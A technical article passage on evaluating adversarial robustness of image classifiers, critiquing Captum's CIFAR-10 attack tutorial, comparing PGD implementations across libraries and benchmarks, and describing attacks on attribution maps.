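### The tutorial's results

Captum's CIFAR-10 tutorial compares random rotations of up to 30 degrees, Gaussian blur and FGSM. It applies the rotations and blur before normalisation, and FGSM after. For the truck picture, 99 of 100 random rotations leave the prediction correct, but the worst one lowers the truck probability to 0.19.

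The tutorial then runs the comparison over part of the test set, in batches of five. The code sets the number of batches to 100, but its loop runs one extra batch, so the results cover 505 pictures.

| Change to the pictures | Correct pictures | Accuracy | Average logit of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | 57.2% | 3.79 |
| Gaussian blur | 263 | 52.1% | 3.00 |
| Rotation, average of 100 attempts | – | 48.6% | 2.86 |
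| Rotation, best of 100 attempts | 442 | 87.5% | 4.86 |
| Rotation, worst of 100 attempts | 38 | 7.5% | 0.70 |
| FGSM, epsilon 0.15 | 15 | 3.0% | −0.82 |

Most of the damage is not visible in the average over rotations. The network got only 38 pictures right at all 100 angles and got 63 wrong at all of them. For the other 404 (80%), whether it was right depended only on the angle. The best-case figure of 87.5% is a poor measure of robustness, because it counts a picture as correct if the network gets it right at any of the 100 angles.

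Even the worst-case figure is probably too high. If 1% of the angles fool the network on a picture, 100 random attempts miss all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A grid of closely spaced angles would search the range more evenly.

Other classifiers have shown the same weakness. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reported 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under worst-case combinations of rotation and translation. Two defences together raised this to 82%. A few random tries were often enough to find a damaging transformation, while gradient methods did not find the worst ones efficiently. Random search is therefore a reasonable way to find a damaging rotation, which has a single parameter, but a poor way to find damaging changes to 3,072 pixel values.

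The FGSM result, which looks like the most damaging, used a budget of about 19/255 in pixel units, more than twice the customary 8/255. To get a budget of 8/255, the user would have to pass an epsilon of 16/255, or about 0.063. The tutorial does not report accuracy at that budget.

The network may have misclassified the clean versions of some of the 15 pictures it got right after the attack. `AttackComparator` still counts these as correct, and this FGSM attack uses Captum's default loss, which can push a picture with a negative true logit towards the right class. Taking the minimum with the clean result, as in the code above, removes such cases.

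The blur figure is also less certain than it looks, because torchvision picks the blur strength at random on every call and the tutorial makes only one attempt per batch.

### A PGD example on the wrong scale

Before the comparison, the tutorial applies FGSM and then targeted PGD to the truck picture. It passes `normalize(image)` to FGSM but `image` to PGD, although both attacks use the same network and bounds of −1 and 1.

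PGD's radius of 0.13 would be 16.6/255 in normalised units, but it is 33/255 on the raw picture, whose values run from 0 to 1. The attack therefore has twice the intended budget relative to the picture's contrast.

The tutorial also passes PGD the raw image instead of the normalised one. The network was trained on values from −1 to 1, where 0 is mid-grey instead of black, so it receives a pale truck with half the normal contrast. PGD changes that picture until the network labels it a ship. The tutorial treats this label as proof that the attack succeeded, but it checks the clean prediction only on the normalised picture, and the network might have labelled the pale truck a ship before the attack. Calling `get_prediction(net, image)` would show whether it did, and passing `normalize(image)` to PGD would correct the example.

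### Searching for the smallest epsilon

`MinParamPerturbation` varies one argument of an attack, named in `arg_name`. It tries values between `arg_min` and `arg_max` at intervals of `arg_step`, and returns the smallest successful value it found along with the corresponding changed input. If no value succeeds, it returns `(None, None)`.

In linear mode, the default, the search starts at `arg_min` and increases the value until the model makes a mistake. The tutorial uses this mode to find the smallest blur that changes the truck's label. It tries odd kernel sizes (the width in pixels of the square that the blur averages) from 1 upwards, with five attempts at each. At size 7, the network labels the truck a car. Because the strength of the blur is random, another run might find a different size.

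The following code searches for the smallest FGSM epsilon in steps of 1/255, using the tutorial's `net`, `normalize`, `image` and `label`:

```python
import torch
from captum.robust import FGSM, MinParamPerturbation

model = torch.nn.Sequential(normalize, net).eval()
loss = torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(reduction="none")
fgsm = FGSM(model, loss, lower_bound=0.0, upper_bound=1.0)
fgsm.zero_thresh = 0.0

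search = MinParamPerturbation(
    forward_func=model, attack=fgsm, arg_name="epsilon",
    arg_min=0.0, arg_max=32.5/255, arg_step=1/255)

y = torch.tensor([label])
adversarial, epsilon = search.evaluate(
    image, target=y, attack_kwargs={"target": y})
```

The label appears twice because `evaluate` uses its `target` to check the prediction but does not pass it to the attack. The upper limit is 32.5/255 because the search excludes `arg_max`, so setting it to 32/255 could leave 32/255 untested. Epsilon is in pixel units because normalisation happens inside the model.

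The same search works for PGD with `arg_name="radius"`, but the step size stays fixed as the radius grows, so the user needs a short wrapper function that scales the step size with the radius.

### When a larger epsilon fails

Binary mode tests a value near the middle of the range, then continues in the lower half if the attack succeeds or the upper half if it fails. For 32 possible values, this takes about six trials, compared with up to 32 in linear mode. However, it assumes that an attack that succeeds at some epsilon also succeeds at every larger one.

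A perfect attack would meet this assumption, but FGSM may not. It uses a single gradient, which is the same for every epsilon, so changing epsilon only moves the result along one line until pixels reach their limits. That line can enter a region where the model is wrong and then leave it again.

The one-variable loss used earlier, L(δ) = δ − 2δ², shows how this happens. Suppose the model errs whenever the loss exceeds 0.1. FGSM from δ = 0 moves to δ = ε, so it succeeds for any ε between about 0.138 and 0.362 and fails beyond that. With a range from 0 to 1 and steps of 0.125, the two modes give different answers:

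| Mode | Values tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0, 0.125, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Binary | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | None |

The binary search fails at 0.5 and then tests no smaller values, so a tester would conclude that FGSM can't fool the model at any epsilon in the range.

Real networks can behave this way after catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of one-step adversarial training. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images at 8/255 and measured its accuracy at different fractions of the FGSM step. Longer steps lowered accuracy more before the collapse, but afterward accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the step (1.6/255) and rose with longer steps. On such a network, a binary search from 0 to 16/255 starts at 8/255, where the attack fails on many images, and for those images it moves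 to larger values instead of smaller ones.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, measured how common such reversals are. For each picture that a network classified correctly both without an attack and after the full FGSM step, they tested 100 points along the line between the two versions. They defined distortion as the share of these pictures with an error at any of these points. In a network trained with a one-step attack, distortion appeared in epoch 22, as accuracy under PGD fell. It disappeared when the network recovered, and returned for good after epoch 72.

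Kim and colleagues trained two networks with multi-step attacks, and neither showed distortion on its training images at any time. Binary search is probably safe on such models up to the budget used in training, but a tester rarely knows beforehand that a model is free of distortion. Linear search is the better default for FGSM, although it can still miss an error region between two grid points.

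### One weak picture stops the batch

Captum's default correctness test returns True only if the model classifies every picture in the batch correctly. As soon as the model misclassifies one picture, the search counts the attack as successful and stops. The result for a batch of 64 is therefore the epsilon for its most vulnerable picture, and the other 63 may need far larger changes.

If the model already misclassifies any clean picture in the batch, a linear search from zero returns zero. The tutorial's network classifies 57.2% of pictures correctly, so the search would return zero for about 94% of random batches of five. The documentation recommends searching one picture at a time. A user can also supply a different `correct_fn`. For example, one that returns True while any picture is still correct makes the search return the epsilon at which the model misclassifies the whole batch.

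### Only an upper bound

Like any attack, the search gives only an upper bound on the smallest successful change. It tries only a grid of values, and FGSM changes each picture in only one direction, so a smaller change in another direction may work. If the search returns `(None, None)`, it gives no bound.

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used formal verification to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification on small networks, and compared it with the changes found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change directly. The attack's distances were often within 6.6% to 13% of the proven minimum. Adversarial training by the method of Mądry's group increased the true minimum by an average of 423% on the paper's MNIST networks. Such proofs were not feasible for large networks at the time. FGSM is a much cruder search than Carlini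 and Wagner's attack, so its smallest epsilon may be much further from the minimum.

### Removing pixels in order of attribution

The tutorial's last example uses an attribution map to choose which pixels to remove. It divides the truck picture into 64 blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and scores them with feature ablation, which replaces one block at a time and measures the effect on the truck logit:

score of a block = z_truck(x) − z_truck(x with that block replaced)

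A high score means removing the block lowers the network's evidence for "truck". The tutorial blanks out the highest-scoring blocks first and uses `MinParamPerturbation` to find how many pixels it must blank out before the label changes. In this search, the label changes to "frog" once 304 of the 1,024 pixels are blanked out.

The number of pixels removed is probably 320 (20 blocks, or 31% of the picture) rather than the reported 304 (19 blocks). The function keeps only pixels with scores strictly below a threshold, and all 16 pixels in a block share one score. Unless two blocks tie at the threshold, it therefore removes one more block than the setting specifies. Even a setting of 0 removes the top-scoring block.

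The tutorial also uses different replacement colours for scoring and removing blocks. Captum's *Feature Ablation* gives zero as the default replacement value. The tutorial scores the normalised picture, where zero is mid-grey, but removes blocks from the raw picture, where zero is black. The ranking therefore shows which blocks matter when they turn grey, but the test turns them black. Setting `apply_before_preproc=False` would make the removed blocks grey too.

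Blacking out these 20 blocks is enough to change this network's label for this picture, but a smaller set might also work. The search tried only one of the roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 20 blocks from 64. Feature ablation also scores each block with all the others present, so it can't detect two blocks that matter only together. If either block alone is enough to identify the truck, removing just one has little effect, and both get low scores.

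The result also doesn't show that the ranking was useful, because the tutorial doesn't compare it with another order. The removed blocks include the front of the truck and parts of the background, and blacking out nearly a third of a small picture might change the label no matter which blocks are removed. A tester could shuffle the scores among the blocks and repeat the search 100 times, for example. If the network usually fails after about 20 randomly chosen blocks, the attribution map has not identified anything special about the truck.

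## The same attacks in other libraries

Captum is an interpretability library, and attacks are a small part of it. Foolbox, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), CleverHans, Torchattacks and SecML-Torch were written mainly for attacking models, and each has its own PGD. The PGD loop is nearly the same in all of these libraries, but the argument names, defaults and assumptions about the model differ.

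The libraries also differ in scope. Torchattacks works only with PyTorch, while Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* describes a single code base for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. ART also supports Keras and scikit-learn. According to *QShield* (2026), ART covers evasion attacks, the family that includes FGSM and PGD, as well as poisoning (corrupting the training data), extraction (copying a model from its outputs) and inference (learning about the training data). SecML-Torch can run its own PGD or use the version in Foolbox or AdvLib, another attack library.

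### Names and defaults

| PGD | Captum | Foolbox | ART | CleverHans (PyTorch) | Torchattacks | SecML-Torch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | `radius` | `epsilons` | `eps` | `eps` | `eps` | `epsilon` |
| Step size | `step_size` | `rel_stepsize` or `abs_stepsize` | `eps_step` | `eps_iter` | `alpha` | `step_size` |
| Number of steps | `step_num` | `steps` | `max_iter` | `nb_iter` | `steps` | `num_steps` |
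| Default budget | none | none | 0.3 | none | 8/255 | none |
| Default step size and number | none | ε/30, 40 | 0.1, 100 | none | 2/255, 10 | none |
| Random start | off | on | off | on | on | user must choose |
| Restarts | repeated calls | `repeat` | `num_random_init` | repeated calls | `MultiAttack` | `restarts` with AdvLib |
| Norms | L-infinity, L2 | L-infinity, L2, L1 | L-infinity, L2, L1 | L-infinity, L2 | L-infinity; L2 in `PGDL2` | L-infinity; others depend on the backend |
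| Input range | unlimited unless set | set in `bounds` | set in `clip_values` | unlimited unless set | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 unless changed |
| Model output | probabilities | logits | whatever the chosen loss needs | logits | logits | logits |
| Default loss | minus log of the output | cross-entropy | the user supplies one | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | cross-entropy |

Of these libraries, only Torchattacks has defaults that suit CIFAR-10 unchanged. Its ten steps of 2/255 total 20/255, enough to cross a ball of radius 8/255 from any starting point. The usage example in its documentation lowers the step to 1/255 but keeps ten steps, for a total of only 10/255. By the formula given earlier, the average pixel then ends about 1.1/255 short of the ball's edge on a linear loss.

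Foolbox scales the step size with the budget, so the same settings work at any epsilon. Its default 40 L-infinity steps of ε/30 total 1.33ε, and its 50 L2 steps of ε/40 total 1.25ε, both less than the 2ε distance across the ball. At ε = 8/255, the L-infinity attack falls short by about 0.9 brightness levels on average, and raising `steps` to 60 removes this shortfall.

ART's default budget of 0.3 is the usual one for MNIST but far too large for CIFAR-10, where a user has to change both `eps` and `eps_step`. Setting `num_random_init` to 1 or more turns on the random start and sets the number of restarts.

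CleverHans has had two interfaces. The source code on the CleverHans site has separate arguments for true and target labels and expects target labels in one-hot form (a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest). The PyTorch version takes one `y` and a `targeted` flag, so code written for one interface will not run on the other. If the user leaves out `y`, the PyTorch version attacks the model's own prediction, which avoids label leaking. If the model already misclassifies a picture, this attack pushes the picture away from the wrong label and may correct the prediction, so the tester should count such pictures as errors from the start.

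Captum's latest known release is from April 2026, and two of the other attack libraries were also in use that year. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) used ART to attack networks that learn one task after another, and *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) used Torchattacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. However, a library that is still in use may not be well maintained. Ecosyste.ms' *Harry24k/adversarial-attacks-pytorch issues and pull requests* lists Torchattacks bug reports that had stayed open for six months to a year, including one titled "FAB is not working".

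### One PGD attack in three libraries

The following code runs the same L-infinity attack in Captum, Torchattacks and Foolbox. It assumes a model that takes pictures with values from 0 to 1, normalises them in its first layer and returns logits:

```python
import torch, torchattacks, foolbox
from captum.robust import PGD

eps, alpha, steps = 8/255, 2/255, 10
model.eval()

# Captum
loss = torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(reduction="none")
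pgd = PGD(model, loss, lower_bound=0.0, upper_bound=1.0)
pgd.fgsm.zero_thresh = 0.0
x_captum = pgd.perturb(images, radius=eps, step_size=alpha,
                       step_num=steps, target=labels, random_start=True)

# Torchattacks
attack = torchattacks.PGD(model, eps=eps, alpha=alpha, steps=steps,
                          random_start=True)
x_torchattacks = attack(images, labels)

# Foolbox
fmodel = foolbox.PyTorchModel(model, bounds=(0, 1), device=images.device)
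attack = foolbox.attacks.LinfProjectedGradientDescentAttack(
    abs_stepsize=alpha, steps=steps, random_start=True)
_, x_foolbox, success = attack(fmodel, images, labels, epsilons=eps)
```

For the three to agree, the user has to set the following by hand:

- In Captum, everything: the three numbers, the loss, both bounds, the random start and the threshold below which it ignores gradient entries.
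- In Foolbox, the budget, the bounds, the number of steps and an absolute step size. Without `abs_stepsize`, each step would be about a quarter of a brightness step instead of two.
- In Torchattacks, nothing, as long as the defaults stay as documented. An example in the project's README calls the number of steps `iters`, a name that the documented class does not accept.

Torchattacks also puts the model into evaluation mode during the attack, which Captum leaves to the user.

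The Torchattacks code takes a sign step, projects onto the ball and then clips, in the same order as Captum's. It averages the loss over the batch, which divides every gradient entry by the batch size but doesn't change its sign.

To compare the outputs pixel by pixel, a tester should set `random_start=False` in all three. Nearly all values should then be equal. A few may differ because rounding can flip the sign of a gradient entry close to zero, and each flip slightly alters the next gradient. With random starts, only the accuracies over many images are comparable.

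A SecML-Torch tutorial shows why this check is worthwhile. SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* runs PGD without a random start on five CIFAR-10 pictures, using the same settings with each of its three backends:

| Attack | SecML-Torch's own PGD | Foolbox | AdvLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ε = 0.1, five steps of 0.02: pictures still correct | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Targeted at "dog", ε = 0.2, ten steps of 0.02: successes | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

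Five images are too few to rank the libraries. But these attacks involve no randomness, so the difference between five successes and one must come from the code. The tutorial doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is the normalisation, which the tutorial adds in SecML-Torch's wrapper instead of in the network. If Foolbox received the network without normalisation, it would compute gradients for the wrong input.

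### ART's fast gradient step under the L1 norm

A user called ego-thales, in *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1*, reported in 2024 that ART's fast gradient method, its generalisation of FGSM to other norms, took the wrong step for L1. ART divided the gradient g by its L1 norm:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₁

This change has the right size but not the best direction. The best L1 step puts the whole budget on the input value k with the largest gradient entry:

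δ_k = ε · sign(g_k), and δ_i = 0 for every other i

Under the linear approximation, ART's step raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂²/‖g‖₁, while the correct step raises it by ε‖g‖_∞, where ‖g‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry. The correct step is never worse, because g_i² ≤ ‖g‖_∞ · |g_i| for every i, and adding these up gives:

‖g‖₂² ≤ ‖g‖_∞ · ‖g‖₁

The report omits the square on ‖g‖₂, which doesn't affect its conclusion. For the gradient (2, −1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.1, ART's step gains 0.15, while the correct step gains 0.2. The gap grows with the number of inputs. If the 3,072 gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image follow a Gaussian distribution, ART's step gains only about a third as much as the correct step.

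The report also proposed extending the method to every norm with p ≥ 1. With q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, the best step for 1 < p < ∞ is:

δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q/p)

For p = 2 this is the normalised gradient. As p grows, the exponent approaches zero and the formula approaches FGSM's sign step.

A maintainer began reviewing ego-thales's pull request with the change. To check whether an installed version has the correction, a user can run the attack with `norm=1` and a small budget on a mid-grey picture and count the changed values. The correct step changes exactly one value. In the discussion, ego-thales suspected that ART's PGD inherits the step from the fast gradient method, so L1 PGD needs the same test.

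Even the correct step does not account for the limits on pixel values. Because of those limits, a good attack with an L1 budget of 12 would spread it over a dozen or more of the largest entries.

### Torchattacks' random start under L2

Ecosyste.ms' list also includes an open bug report titled "Incorrect random start of PGD L2". The code published by Torchattacks shows a likely cause. It picks a random direction and then a random distance from the original picture:

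r = ε · U

Here U is uniform between 0 and 1. The formula doesn't raise U to the power 1/d, where d is the number of input values, as Captum's L2 start does despite its other faults. Half of Torchattacks' starting points therefore fall within half the radius, where a uniform draw from a ball in 3,072 dimensions would almost never land.

The fault probably has little effect on the strength of the attack, because every start is still inside the ball and one near the centre is a shorter distance from any point on the surface. But restarts may become more alike. Raising `r` to the power `1 / d_flat.size(1)` before the code uses it would correct the distribution.

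### AttackBench

Reading code shows that implementations differ but not how much the differences matter. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks under one protocol. They came from Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and the attack authors' own code. Captum was not included. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks, one of them undefended, and four ImageNet networks.

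A wrapper around the model limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture. After that, it returned a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack could finish without making progress. The wrapper also recorded the best adversarial example found at any point, so that libraries that return only the last one were not penalized.

Attacks such as PGD need a fixed perturbation budget ε, while others look for the smallest successful change. To compare them, Cinà's group ran each fixed-budget attack inside a search over ε. The search doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success, then narrows the interval. It runs ten trials, and PGD gets about 100 steps in each.

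The group scored each attack by its curve of robust accuracy against budget. Let A be the area under that curve and A* the area under the best curve, which takes the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found for each picture. Let ρ be the clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. The score, called local optimality, is:

ξ = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

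An attack that matches the best curve scores 1, and one that never changes a prediction scores 0. For example, if ρ = 0.9 and ε₀ = 0.1, then ρε₀ is 0.09. If A* is 0.03 and A is 0.045, the score is (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.03) = 0.75. The global optimality is the average score over the networks. The scale is relative, since a better attack than any of the 102 would lower every existing score.

FGSM leaves programmers little room to differ. Under L-infinity, its scores were identical across five libraries on every CIFAR-10 network. PGD's scores varied. The averages below are calculated from the results for the individual networks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

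| PGD from | L-infinity, undefended network | L-infinity, average of five | L2, average of five | L2, lowest success rate with no limit on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9 | 93.2 | 54.7 | 99.3% |
| Foolbox | 95.4 | 91.2 | 79.7 | 99.7% |
| Torchattacks | 88.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 99.4% |
| DeepRobust | 86.0 | 89.1 | 58.7 | 9.5% |
| ART | 77.4 | 88.2 | 82.4 | 84.7% |

Under L-infinity, the averages are within five points of each other, and no library does best on every network. The largest gap is on the undefended network, where very small changes succeed. Much of that gap probably comes from step size. Foolbox's default step shrinks with the budget, while Torchattacks' default stays at 2/255, which is too coarse for finding smaller changes. A tester who sets the step by hand for one fixed budget would see a smaller difference.

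Results under L2 are less predictable: AdvLib's PGD was the best under L-infinity but the worst under L2. Torchattacks had the highest L2 average despite its faulty random start, which supports the view that the fault is minor. Even with no limit on the budget, DeepRobust's L2 attack fooled one network on only 9.5% of pictures, when a working attack should reach 100%.

The scores of such failed attacks should be read with caution. When Torchattacks' version of APGD received pictures in batches, it stopped after one forward pass without computing a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended network was 5.2%, about the share of clean pictures that the network misclassifies. By the definition of local optimality it should have scored close to 0, but the published score is 66. The success rate is the better guide in these cases. When the group gave the same code one picture at a time, it scored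 98.5 and was among the best. The cause is unclear and may involve the benchmark's wrapper, but anyone who runs this APGD in batches should check that the pictures have changed.

ART's APGD under the L1 norm scored 26, against 90.9 for the original code. Cinà and colleagues found that ART starts the attack from five random points by default, while the original code starts from one. The extra starts used up the passes before the search could try smaller budgets. The low score is due more to the test protocol than to an error in ART, because five starts would normally help in a test at one fixed budget with enough computation.

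The default loss also affected the scores. On ImageNet under L-infinity, AdvLib's APGD scored 97 and the original code scored 39.1. The group points out that AdvLib defaults to the difference of logits ratio, while the original uses cross-entropy.

Torchattacks' DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, crashed with an indexing error on certain labels. The L0 version of Foolbox's FMN, which also searches for the smallest adversarial change, crashed during projection.

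In the benchmark, the fast gradient methods in ART and Foolbox had the same L1 scores as each other on each of the five CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from 11 to 48. Foolbox therefore probably took the same suboptimal L1 step that was reported as a fault in ART.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues report no new experiments but advise practitioners to audit an implementation before relying on it. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) reports mean success rates of 48.52% for attacks from ART, 43.80% for Foolbox and 40.58% for custom code. The choice of attack mattered far more, with success rates of 33.06% for FGSM and 64.70% for AutoAttack. Unless each library ran the same mix of attacks, the library averages don't isolate the quality of the code.

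### Attacks and explanations in one package or two

Interpretability toolkits besides Captum also include attacks. AllenNLP Interpret, a toolkit for language models from the Allen Institute for AI, combines saliency maps with two attacks. HotFlip uses gradients to choose words to replace, and input reduction removes words as long as the prediction stays the same. Google's Learning Interpretability Tool also includes HotFlip. These attacks edit text and have no norm ball. SecML, an older library from the SecML-Torch researchers, added explanation methods to a collection of attacks. IBM's researchers released separate libraries, ART for attacks and AI Explainability 360 for explanations.

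Using one package for attacks and attribution is practical because both methods receive the model in the same form. In Captum, both accept several input tensors, extra model arguments and the same kinds of target, and both obtain gradients from the same internal functions. A user who combines Captum with Foolbox has to make sure that both use the same normalisation, bounds and device. Otherwise, an attribution map may describe a different input from the one the attack produced. Using one package also avoids a second installation and the version conflicts it can bring.

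The drawback is that attacks can be neglected in a library whose developers and users care mostly about something else. Captum's release notes up to version 0.8.0 list only one change to its attacks after their introduction, and routine use on batches would expose its L2 faults. Dedicated libraries attract users who compare success rates and report anomalies, as the issues about ART and Torchattacks show. They also have more attacks, so a tester can switch from PGD to APGD without rewriting the evaluation. However, AttackBench found several faults in dedicated libraries too.

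With the corrected settings, Captum's FGSM and L-infinity PGD are sufficient when the user only needs a successful attack, for example to show that a model is vulnerable, teach how the attacks work, produce altered images for attribution, or test a model with mixed inputs where only some values may change. If PGD finds an error within the budget and the valid range, the model does make that error, regardless of the library's quality.

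A dedicated library is necessary when the conclusion depends on attacks failing, as it does when publishing a robust accuracy, comparing defences, or testing a defence that may hide its gradients. Captum can run targeted attacks and accepts other loss functions, but it lacks the adaptive step sizes and gradient-free attack that these evaluations also need. L1 attacks and direct searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation require a dedicated library too. For L2 attacks, Torchattacks or Foolbox is safer than patching Captum. Models outside PyTorch need Foolbox or ART.

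Running PGD with the same settings in two libraries on a few hundred images is a quick way to check a published accuracy figure. If the accuracies differ by more than the random starts can explain, at least one of the configurations is wrong.

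## Using attacks and attribution maps together

A saliency map, the simplest kind of attribution map, comes from the same kind of backward pass as an FGSM perturbation. For an input x with correct class y, the two are:

saliency of input value i = |∂z_y/∂x_i|

FGSM change to input value i = ε · sign(∂L/∂x_i)

The map uses the absolute value of the derivative, while FGSM uses only its sign. The map also differentiates the logit of one class, whereas FGSM differentiates the loss, which depends on all the logits.

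### A feature that hardly shows

Suppose a classifier has three input features and two classes, "truck" and "ship". The ship logit is always 0, and the truck logit is 2x_1 − x_2 + 0.001x_3. For an input that is a truck, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 gives:

| Feature | Saliency | Share of the map | FGSM change | Fall in the truck logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66.6% | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 33.3% | +0.1 | 0.1 |
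| 3 | 0.001 | 0.03% | −0.1 | 0.0001 |

FGSM moves all three features equally far, even though feature 3 is black in a map scaled so that feature 1 is white. Captum's default gradient threshold, however, leaves feature 3 unmoved once the model's confidence reaches 99.9%. Otherwise, the FGSM perturbation gives every feature the same weight, so it doesn't work as an attribution map.

The map is a better guide to the attack. Perturbing a feature by ε lowers the logit by ε times that feature's saliency, so in this example the map correctly ranks the features by how much each one helps the attacker. But the dark areas are easy to misread. If the model had 3,000 features like the third, each would still look black, but together they would lower the logit by 0.3. That is as much as features 1 and 2 combined, so half of the attack's effect would come from the dark areas.

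Scaling a map to its own maximum also hides how vulnerable the model is overall. If the truck logit is 1.2, FGSM needs a budget of 1.2/3.001 ≈ 0.4 to change the label. Dividing only the logit by 10 reduces this budget to 0.04, and dividing all three weights by 10 as well returns it to 0.4, but the scaled map looks the same in every case.

With real classifiers there is the further problem that the map follows only one logit. A pixel that raises the truck and car logits equally is bright in the truck map, but changing it doesn't bring the model closer to answering "car". A pixel that affects only the car logit is black in the truck map, and an attacker can use it. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) addresses this in Grad-CAM, a method that builds coarser maps from a network's internal layers, by differentiating the gap between the true logit and an aggregate of the others. One can do the same for a saliency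 map in Captum:

```python
from captum.attr import Saliency

def rival_lead(x):
    z = model(x)
    true = z.gather(1, labels[:, None]).squeeze(1)
    rival = z.scatter(1, labels[:, None], -1e9).amax(dim=1)
    return rival - true

vulnerability = Saliency(rival_lead).attribute(images)
needed = -rival_lead(images) / vulnerability.flatten(1).sum(dim=1)
```

Here `needed` estimates the smallest L-infinity budget at which the strongest wrong class would overtake the correct one if the logits were linear. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) tested a similar estimate for L2 in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. On 1,000 validation images from each of MNIST and ImageNet, their estimate correlated closely with the distances that Carlini and Wagner's attack found. This kind of estimate would be badly wrong for a model with masked gradients.

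A saliency map can show which individual pixels most affect the chosen score when changed very slightly. It can't show that a dark region is safe from attack or how large a change the model can withstand.

Some researchers have nevertheless found the overlap useful. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that adversarial perturbations come to match class-discriminative pixels late in training. Its method uses saliency maps to imitate adversarial training, and it improved robustness on four image datasets. *FAME* (2026) instead uses the perturbation from an iterative attack as an attribution map, which requires an attack that changes some pixels more than others.

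*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) compares FGSM with an attack that changes pixels with larger SHAP values more. A SHAP value estimates a pixel's contribution, averaged over many combinations of features. FGSM caused 52% misclassifications and the SHAP attack 73%. On a dataset of animal faces, the figures were 69% and 98%. However, epsilon was 0.2 for FGSM and 50 or 60 for the SHAP attack, and it multiplies a different quantity in each. For a linear score, no perturbation in the same L-infinity ball is more effective than FGSM's, so the SHAP attack may have done better by changing a few pixels much more than FGSM did.

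### Attacks that keep the label and change the map

An attacker can also target the attribution map. If a doctor uses a scan's attribution map to choose where to take a biopsy, moving the bright area could harm the patient even though the model's diagnosis stays correct.

A small perturbation can change a gradient attribution map without changing the score. For example, a small ReLU network can compute the score S(x) = max(2x_1, 2x_2). At x = (1.00, 0.99), the score is 2 and its gradient is (2, 0), so the map assigns all the attribution to the first feature. Lowering x_1 and raising x_2 by 0.01 each gives (0.99, 1.00), where the score is still 2 but the gradient is (0, 2), so all the attribution moves to the second feature.

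Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such changes in real classifiers. With I(x) for the map, scaled so that its entries add up to 1, and D for a measure of how much two maps differ, their problem is:

maximise over δ: D(I(x), I(x + δ))

subject to: ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε and the predicted class of x + δ is the same as that of x

They tried three choices of D. The top-k attack lowers the scores of the k pixels that were originally most important, the mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of gravity as far as possible, and the targeted attack concentrates the map in a chosen region. The search is essentially PGD on D, with sign steps and clipping. It returns the point that changes the map most without changing the label.

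To attack an attribution map, PGD needs the map's gradient, which involves second derivatives of the network. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and PGD would leave the input unchanged. Ghorbani and colleagues computed the gradient by replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, then tested the resulting images on the original network. BPDA had earlier used the same kind of substitution to break defences whose gradients were unusable.

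"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" reports attacks on the attribution maps of 512 ImageNet pictures that a SqueezeNet classifier labeled correctly. The attacks used 300 steps of size 0.5, with budgets up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The maps came from simple gradients, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a reference picture) and DeepLIFT. No attack changed a label, and the model's confidence hardly changed. In one example, the bright area of the map moved from a trailer truck to the cloud above it.

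The baseline was random noise that changed every pixel by +8 or −8. It left less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000 for each of the three attribution methods, while two unrelated maps would share about 2%. The top-k and mass-centre attacks changed the maps far more than the noise did, and integrated gradients was the most robust method. The overlap figure overstates the effect of random noise, because the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same.

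Ghorbani's group also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by the training images that affected it most. The attack is a single FGSM step with the influence score in place of the loss. On 200 images of roses and sunflowers, with a budget of 8, only two of the original five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. One manipulated photograph has a map that spells out "this explanation was manipulated". They used gradient descent to minimise:

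‖h(x + δ) − h_target‖² + γ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

Here h is the attribution map, f is the network's output, and γ is the weight the attack gives to keeping that output unchanged. The attack doesn't restrict the perturbation to a norm ball. The researchers measured afterwards how similar the images were.

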